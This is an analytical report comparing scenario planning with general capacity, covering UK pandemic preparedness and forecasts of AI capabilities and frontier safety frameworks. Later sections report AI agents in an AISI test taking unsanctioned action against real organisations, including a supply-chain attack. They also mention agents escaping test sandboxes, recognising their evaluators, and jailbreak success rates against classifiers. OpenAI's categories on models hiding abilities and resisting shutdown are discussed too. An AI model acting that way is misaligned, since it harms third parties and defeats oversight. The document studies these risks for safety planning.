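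After Cygnus, the government identified weaknesses in its pandemic planning but did not fix many of them. In February 2017 a committee of ministers asked for planning across pandemics with different characteristics, for work on more radical ways to control transmission, and for a study of whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the following month but left all three out of its work plan. By August, Hammond was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019, while staff worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

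Yellowhammer is only part of the explanation, because the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline. The operation may also have helped the pandemic response. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff for it and could redeploy them during the pandemic. The inquiry also heard that the work had left officials with larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Dowden was defending his own department's priorities, but it is plausible that staff and knowledge gained in planning for one scenario were useful in a very different one.

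### The inquiry's recommendations and the government's response

Hallett made ten recommendations, listed in full on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* page. She wanted risk assessors to stop relying on single worst cases, to examine a wider range of scenarios for each risk, and to consider prevention. She also asked for one national strategy for emergencies that affect the whole of society, with a section for each type of emergency and a full reassessment every three years. This structure is close to FEMA's base plan with hazard annexes.

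Hallett made several other recommendations to stop lessons from being lost. The government should hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings of any exercise within three months, and publish an action plan within six. Outsiders should form "red teams" to challenge official advice. She also wanted the Cabinet Office to take over preparation for the largest emergencies from individual departments, and an independent statutory body to assess the country's readiness.

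Some of the officials responsible for the old system went further towards general capacity. Christopher Wormald, who had run the health department since 2016, told the inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now thought in terms of flexible capabilities. Hallett agreed that Britain needed such capabilities, but she wanted to keep planning for scenarios too. Ministers who have never considered when a lockdown might be justified, or what harm it would do, have to work this out during the pandemic.

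The UK Government published its response to the first Covid Inquiry report in January 2025. Ministers broadly agreed with the report but avoided setting up the independent body that Hallett had called her most important recommendation (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In its mid-2025 update, the Government marked the recommendation to publish regular preparedness reports as closed (UK Government, 2025).

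By July 2026 the Cabinet Office had reported holding the largest national pandemic exercise in the country's history and strengthening its own role in the biggest emergencies. But it still puts one department in charge of each risk, a model Hallett wanted to abolish for such emergencies, and it still uses a single reasonable worst case for each risk in the register. The pandemic scenario is much broader than it was, though. The UK Government gives an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance of causing a pandemic within five years, a range that includes the old estimate for influenza. It also maintains stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many emergencies share.

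### South Korea after MERS

South Korea did well against Covid-19 with preparations that grew out of one disease, which weakens any argument from the British case against scenario plans in general. During its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people and screened travellers for fever. Afterwards it built up spare isolation beds, rooms equipped for ventilation and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, health officials used these to find and isolate people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and combined it with quarantine and early limits on travel.

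MERS, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus, so South Korea's preparations fit the new pandemic well. This was partly luck, since a country that had just suffered a severe influenza epidemic might have bought different things. But the South Koreans also believed they could stop a virus from spreading, and they paid for the means to do it. In the formula, they had a high s as well as a high f.

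Britain had studied the same outbreak. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials held Exercise Alice, whose scenario began with three MERS patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's use of quarantine and agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on the South Korean response, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it didn't complete the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine. In September 2020 it acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the response in Asia might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. Britain had therefore worked through a scenario that resembled Covid-19 quite closely four years in advance, but mostly didn't act on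 the lessons.

British officials had also shown that a specific plan could work. During the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, they screened arrivals at the airports that received more than 97% of the relevant travellers, and traced contacts. Britain had three cases and no onward spread, but officials had not designed these arrangements for thousands of patients.

It is harder to say how much South Korea's preparations contributed. The country acted early at the border as well as in the laboratory, and its population had recent experience of an outbreak. Hallett heard only that there may be lessons in its approach. Still, testing and isolation are an obvious way to reduce infections, and South Korea could expand them in January 2020 because it had already prepared to do so.

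### General preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

If general capacity matters, countries with more of it should have lost fewer people to Covid-19. The Global Health Security Index allows a rough check. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published it in 2019, scoring 195 countries on abilities such as detecting and responding to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second. Hallett thought such rankings had given ministers false comfort, because nobody asked what the country was prepared for.

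Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, handled the first months of the pandemic. Other early studies found that countries with higher scores had more recorded deaths. But these countries also tend to have older populations, who are far more likely to die of Covid-19, and better systems for recording deaths.

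*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a much larger study, dealt with some of these problems. It examined estimated infections and fatality rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. Age structure alone explained nearly half of the variation in fatality rates. After adjusting for age and other factors, the study still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

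Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) later found that countries with higher scores did have lower mortality. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which include unrecorded Covid-19 deaths. They compared each country's figure with the one expected from its age structure, and controlled for income. But the result depended on one research institute's estimates, and the team could not reproduce it with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

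These studies are therefore only weak evidence for or against general preparedness. A country can score well for having laboratories and written plans even if its ministers use them late or not at all. The index also mixes general capacity with preparations for particular diseases, so even a strong correlation would not show which had saved lives.

### Fit, and a sample of one

Planners have some control over how well a plan fits the emergency that occurs, because they decide how narrowly to define the scenario. Britain's influenza plan did not fit Covid-19, but a plan for a new pathogen spreading by any route would have. Measures can also be useful beyond the scenario they were designed for. Laboratories and isolation beds built for MERS are useful against many infections, whereas a stock of influenza antivirals is of little use against a coronavirus. A planner can therefore use a single,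 detailed scenario to decide what to buy, then check each purchase against different scenarios, a step the British system skipped.

One pandemic is much weaker evidence about whether the bet on influenza was a bad one. A plan with a fit of 0.8 misses one time in five. If someone initially thought f was equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3, a single miss should raise their probability for the lower figure from 50% to about 78%. That leaves more than a one in five chance that the plan was a good bet despite the miss. Officials took their 3% from twentieth-century pandemics, which were all influenza, and the next pandemic may be too.

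The evidence that Britain had too little capacity doesn't depend on which virus arrived. The Cygnus exercise simulated an influenza pandemic, the scenario officials had chosen to plan for. It exposed the shortages more than three years before Covid-19.

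## Forecasts of AI capabilities and what then happened

AI has no record of disasters comparable to the three twentieth-century influenza pandemics that British officials could look back on, so people who prepare for an AI disaster rely on forecasts. Forecasters may try to predict when AI will acquire an ability, what kind of harm the ability makes possible, the route by which that harm will happen, or how severe it will be. The kind of harm and its severity go into r, the scenario's share of the expected loss, and the route goes into f, the plan's fit. The date determines when a plan has to be ready, but it isn't in the formula.

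A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on another. The British officials, for example, correctly expected a huge pandemic but were wrong about which virus would cause it.

### An expert-level virology test

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked 22 "superforecasters", who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median expert said 0.3%.

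Respondents then answered again, assuming that AI had acquired particular abilities by early 2026. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Under that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

The median respondent didn't expect AI to reach that score until after 2030, according to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, months after the survey and more than five years earlier than forecast.

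The forecasters were wrong partly because they didn't know what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. The median virologist is a lower bar than the top team, but forecasters who had known about this result would have had good reason to doubt a date after 2030.

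The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of their best models private and guarded them against jailbreaks, and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A fall from 1.25% to 0.4% removes 68% of the risk, so these experts in effect estimated f × s at 0.68. In the earlier example, where general capacity prevents 0.20 of all losses, a plan that good is the better purchase if r exceeds about 0.29. This overstates what a developer's plan could achieve, because it assumes a DNA-screening law, which no developer can enact. Keeping model weights private may not work for long either. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models,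 found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, had the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in biology may be different.

### From the test to the laboratory

Answering questions about virology is much easier than growing a virus. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI models help beginners with the practical work. It gave 153 novices laboratory materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks to do three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and produce a virus by inserting DNA into human cells. Some could use only the internet, while the others also had several AI models, including some without their biological safeguards.

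In the internet group, 6.6% of people finished all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people versus four. With so few people finishing, the trial provides little evidence about a modest effect, but it makes a large one unlikely for mid-2025 models.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a median forecast of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though the ranking is uncertain because the groups were so small.

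The two surveys erred in opposite directions. Respondents expected models to reach the virology score years later than they did, but greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. Planners can't correct for both errors by assuming that AI will always exceed expectations, because a high test score doesn't measure how much harm a model makes possible.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said the risk would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group. But they didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Given what happened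 with the virology test, those forecasts could easily be too low.

The forecasts are weakest on severity. Both surveys asked about outbreaks above a minimum size, set at 100,000 deaths in the first and at either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in the second. Neither threshold indicates how much worse an outbreak might be. Forecasters also disagreed widely about the probability. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, those probabilities would mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a probability of 0.15% to 1.0% a year for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, and its reviewers were also very uncertain.

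Experience won't settle this disagreement for a long time, because almost every year will pass without an outbreak whether the true risk is 0.005% or 1%. The survey's definition also includes laboratory accidents, so even a reliable figure for the total risk would not show how much AI adds to it.

### Hacking ability in 2026

Forecasts about hacking are easier to check because researchers can direct a model at a practice network and see whether it gets in. They can also compare many models on the same tasks.

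In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted its release because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

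Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI couldn't establish whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding new ones. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so people may have been looking harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So even after the release, public evidence could answer only part of what a forecaster would have had to predict.

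A seven-month error is small compared with five years, but it is still serious for an organisation that needs a year to replace old software.

AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The length multiplies by about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by about 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. By that point the measurement was failing, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

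AI models have also finished AISI's practice networks. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to finish.

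AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two models had solved it.

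| Results published | Practice network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

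GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but nobody watching it, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. The forecast was still wrong, because AISI had designed the network without human defenders and expected it to last longer even so.

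AISI had also been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still outpaced them, as the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (Curs de Guvernare) notes. Few organisations have better data on what models can do, so ignorance of current capabilities can't explain AISI's errors, though it can explain some of the virology error.

One explanation is that progress itself sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. On the company's own index, models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

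According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration may not extend to every field. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's answers and developers can train on the results, so planners would be guessing if they assumed the same speed-up in laboratory biology.

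### Trend lines and incidents

Some of this progress has been fairly predictable. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

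Going from one hour to 27 hours takes between four and five doublings. At the original trend of seven months per doubling, models would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, about 13 months later than they did. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A planner who had extended the 2025 trend would have expected this progress too late, but would have been much closer than someone who had relied on the virology survey.

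Any one model's position on the line is much less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these tasks are tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing far shorter horizons on real projects. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If Naam is right, the trend can forecast benchmark results well without reliably predicting when a model becomes dangerous outside a test. AISI likewise cautions that its own trend can't show when AI will reach a particular threshold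 or how it will perform against defended systems.

Even a perfect trend line would omit most of what a planner needs to know about an incident, including the person or model responsible, the target and the method of entry. AISI encountered this problem in 2026, when AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the intended target relies on.

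AISI was measuring hacking ability because it correctly expected that ability to become dangerous. It had also studied some of the ways a test could go wrong. In March it published a benchmark of whether agents could break out of the sealed environments in which researchers run them. In April it reported that an agent inside such an environment had worked out which organisation was testing it. The forecast and this research were not enough to prevent the harm, and AISI had to change the security of its evaluations after the incident.

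Forecasters have done better at naming broad classes of harm. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, treated AI-assisted hacking largely as a hypothetical danger in 2025. Its 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. But such forecasts are easy to get right, because anyone who lists hacking, biological weapons, fraud and a few other dangers will probably be right about at least one. A warning about AI-assisted hacking covered the AI-powered hack that took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days, but it gave the department no particular reason to expect the attack.

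### Whether poor forecasts favour general capacity

Whether an organisation should give up on scenarios and spend everything on general capacity depends on what the forecasts got wrong. Doing so might be reasonable, given that experts can miss by five years and specialists with the best data can miss within a single year.

Not knowing when a capability will arrive is, by itself, a weak argument for general capacity. A developer may be confident that people will try to use its models to make a pathogen, but not know whether a model will be good enough to help them next year or in 2031. Having a classifier ready too early costs money for maintenance, but having it ready too late means it prevents nothing in the meantime. A developer that trusted the median virology forecast and allowed three years to build its safeguards would not yet have started when o3 passed the threshold in 2025.

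A plan prevents less loss if it is finished after the dangerous ability arrives. In the earlier example, with r at 0.6, f at 0.5 and s at 0.8, the plan prevents 0.24 of the total loss. Suppose the ability already exists, the losses fall evenly over five years, and the plan takes 18 months to build. The plan then prevents only 0.168, less than the 0.20 from general capacity. But if hiring staff and settling who has authority takes a year, the 0.20 also falls, to 0.16. A capability that arrives sooner than expected reduces the value of both the plan and general capacity, so uncertainty about the date is mainly a reason to start early.

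The exceptions are safeguards that become less effective over time. Vaccines expire, and people who want to misuse a model keep finding new ways around a classifier, so a safeguard built many years early may not work when someone needs it. For these safeguards, predicting the date of an incident correctly matters almost as much as preparing for the right kind of incident.

The argument for general capacity is much stronger when nobody knows which route an attack will take. Suppose attackers could break into a company in ten equally likely and equally damaging ways, and the company's plan covers three of them. Then f is 0.3, and with the same r and s the plan prevents 0.144, which is below 0.20. Zero Energy was similar because its designers had planted no route, so the models had to find their own. A plan to block one technique would have been unlikely to stop them.

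After the April result, AISI recommended regular updates, strict access control, secure configuration and thorough logging. After Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to reassess their resilience, and said that none of the advice was new, only more urgent. These measures work against many kinds of break-in, whether a person or a model carries them out, but they would do very little about a pathogen. A company that follows the advice is still using a forecast about the class of harm to decide where to spend its money, and its measures are general only within that class.

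In biology, a safeguard can work even if the forecast of when it would be needed was wrong. Someone who wants to build a virus from synthetic DNA has to obtain the DNA, whichever chatbot they used and whenever it became good enough to help, so screening DNA orders is useful in many versions of the scenario. It is therefore plausible that the experts in the 2025 survey were badly wrong about when the danger would arrive but roughly right that safeguards could remove most of it. Screening depends on most sellers taking part, which is why the survey asked about a legal requirement.

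Uncertainty about severity favors general capacity in a different way, by making r uncertain. In the earlier example, the plan was the better choice on average only if the developer was more than 80% sure of the high value of r. The 25th and 75th percentiles of the outbreak forecasts differ by a factor of 200, so that much confidence is hard to justify from the surveys alone.

The cyber tests also suggest that an organisation waiting for a warning sign before completing a scenario plan would have to act on a very early sign. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview first finished the weakly defended network, and it solved the hardened one in every completed run. AISI had needed five months just to build the test. Scores on Zero Energy did not rise gradually enough to provide a warning. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the next model tested succeeded every time.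 An organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems would have had to start well before any model beat even the weakly defended network.

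## Developers' plans for named catastrophic risks

The leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance what a company will do once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A developer can plan this way even if it can't say when its models will become dangerous. Each framework names a few catastrophic risks and explains how the company will test for them and guard against them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework.

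The frameworks started from if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a stated condition is met. In Anthropic's first version, the condition was a capability threshold and the measure was a package of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and procedures for revising the policy. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times.

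### A biological scenario, from threat model to release

Anthropic has followed one scenario through to a release decision. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a threat model in which individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. These people lack expertise that a good enough model could supply. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the current threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

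Nobody can safely test directly whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, so evaluators measure related abilities, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests, using scores chosen beforehand to indicate that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, because an attacker might manage to do the same. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

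These tests are easy to do badly. Anthropic (2026) lists its own lapses on its policy page. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had run some without basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. The delay hardly matters, but a model that can't reason first will look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

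In the same month, Anthropic began requiring safeguards unless its staff could make the case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Previously, staff had to show that the model had crossed the threshold before adding them. The change mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons, and that it was the first to get the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later said that the available tests could neither rule out a high biological risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). A company that required proof before adding the safeguards would therefore have released the model without them.

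Anthropic had published a plan for the safeguards seven months earlier. They have four layers:

- Access controls decide who gets the standard safeguards and who, after vetting, gets an exemption, for example to do safety testing.
- Classifiers read the user's request and the model's answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway.
- Slower monitoring looks at conversations afterwards. A cheap model can scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a better one.
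- A rapid-response procedure handles new jailbreaks by retraining the classifiers, with escalation to human reviewers in unclear cases.

ASL-3 also includes protection against the theft of model weights, because a thief could run the model without any classifier. Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, keep central logs, and set up decoys such as fake weights. Most of these measures would help in many kinds of incident. The classifiers are specific to the scenario, but the logs, user vetting and response procedure developed under the scenario plan are general capacity.

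In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7%. The system Anthropic deployed in May might have performed differently.

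A fall from 86% to 4.4% is a reduction of about 95%, but that doesn't mean that *s*, the share of the loss that the plan prevents, is 0.95, because a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who gets one forbidden answer is still far from having a weapon. Repeated attempts also create more opportunities for the slower monitoring to detect the user, so the layers together give more protection than the classifier's score suggests.

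Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and has to keep its classifiers up to date with what they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to search for jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the system had met the goal of at least matching all the participants combined. Automating the search lets Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, but the result also suggests that an attacker with a capable model could automate the same search.

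In February 2026 Anthropic rated the remaining risk from this scenario "very low but not negligible". That is the company's own judgement, and as with the outbreak forecasts, years without a disaster would do little to confirm it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, critics questioned whether it had kept a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of the next level. Obsolete pointed out that it had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy did not include the warning tests, though. That month, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological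 scenario involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That is reasonable for this scenario, but the timing makes it look as if Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

A company can't put every danger through this process. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and adopted five criteria, all of which a risk has to meet to join its "Tracked Categories":

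- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal route from the AI capability to the harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can undo it.

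Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. These criteria match the arithmetic of scenario plans quite well. Severity raises r, and a known causal route makes a plan more likely to fit well. The last criterion selects fast or irreversible harms, which general response capacity does little to limit.

Persuasion, meaning the use of AI to manipulate opinion on a large scale, was on the earlier list but didn't meet the new criteria. OpenAI didn't say which criteria it failed, but did say that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the framework was only for harms that met its definition of severe. That definition is based on deaths, injuries and economic damage, so it provides no obvious way to measure the harm from a distorted election. Manipulation can also build up slowly, and it is hard to show how much of a change in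 opinion a model caused.

OpenAI meant general measures, rather than a tracked category, to cover persuasion. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's investigators look for influence operations among its users. The company also works on technical standards for labelling the origin of media and supports state laws on the subject. One advantage of this approach is that investigators can act against small campaigns that would never reach a threshold for severe harm. But unlike a tracked category, none of these measures requires OpenAI to hold back a model because it is too persuasive.

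OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation a year later because of new laws in California and Europe. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers the subject and explains how its practices matched those laws.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a list of "Research Categories", for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. The severity of nuclear weapons was not in doubt, but OpenAI said that it can't fully study the risk on its own because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and that anyone trying to build a weapon faces large physical obstacles. The same list covers models that hide their abilities during tests, undermine their own safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI said it put several of these risks there because threat models were immature or good measurements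 were lacking. A very serious risk can therefore get a weaker plan because nobody knows how to measure it.

The agent that pays unapproved accounts would cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as would most fraud, so these harms fall below the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they handle smaller harms through other policies, so the exclusion is deliberate. Still, someone who reads only a company's framework will learn very little about how well the company is prepared for the most common incidents.

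### Different thresholds for the same danger

Two companies that agree on the danger may still act at different points. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

| Danger | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds |
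| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without human intervention | Can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to recruit |
| Hacking | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time | Can replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |
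| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Research category | A threshold for widely used systems with access to sensitive assets |

The two companies' thresholds in the first row are fairly close. They differ much more for AI research, where progress at three times the old speed would put a model over Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's one-fifth mark. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from 2024 and Anthropic from the pace it would expect without much help from AI.

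Because OpenAI compares new models with a fixed date, 2021, it also counts small increases in risk that build up over several releases. If a company instead compared each new model with the best models already on sale, each release would add only a little risk, and none might ever reach the threshold. Both companies do consider their rivals when they choose safeguards, however. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm the release rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

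### Anthropic's change from thresholds to risk reports

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to automatically stop training when safeguards were not ready. The thresholds remain, but each now has two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

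Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. The biological tests had shown that it could be unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made thresholds a poor basis for public agreement about when to act. Anthropic had also found that lists of controls for future safety levels were too rigid, so it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its systems. It had also hoped that governments would turn such policies into rules for all developers, but American politics had since moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

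The main argument was that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

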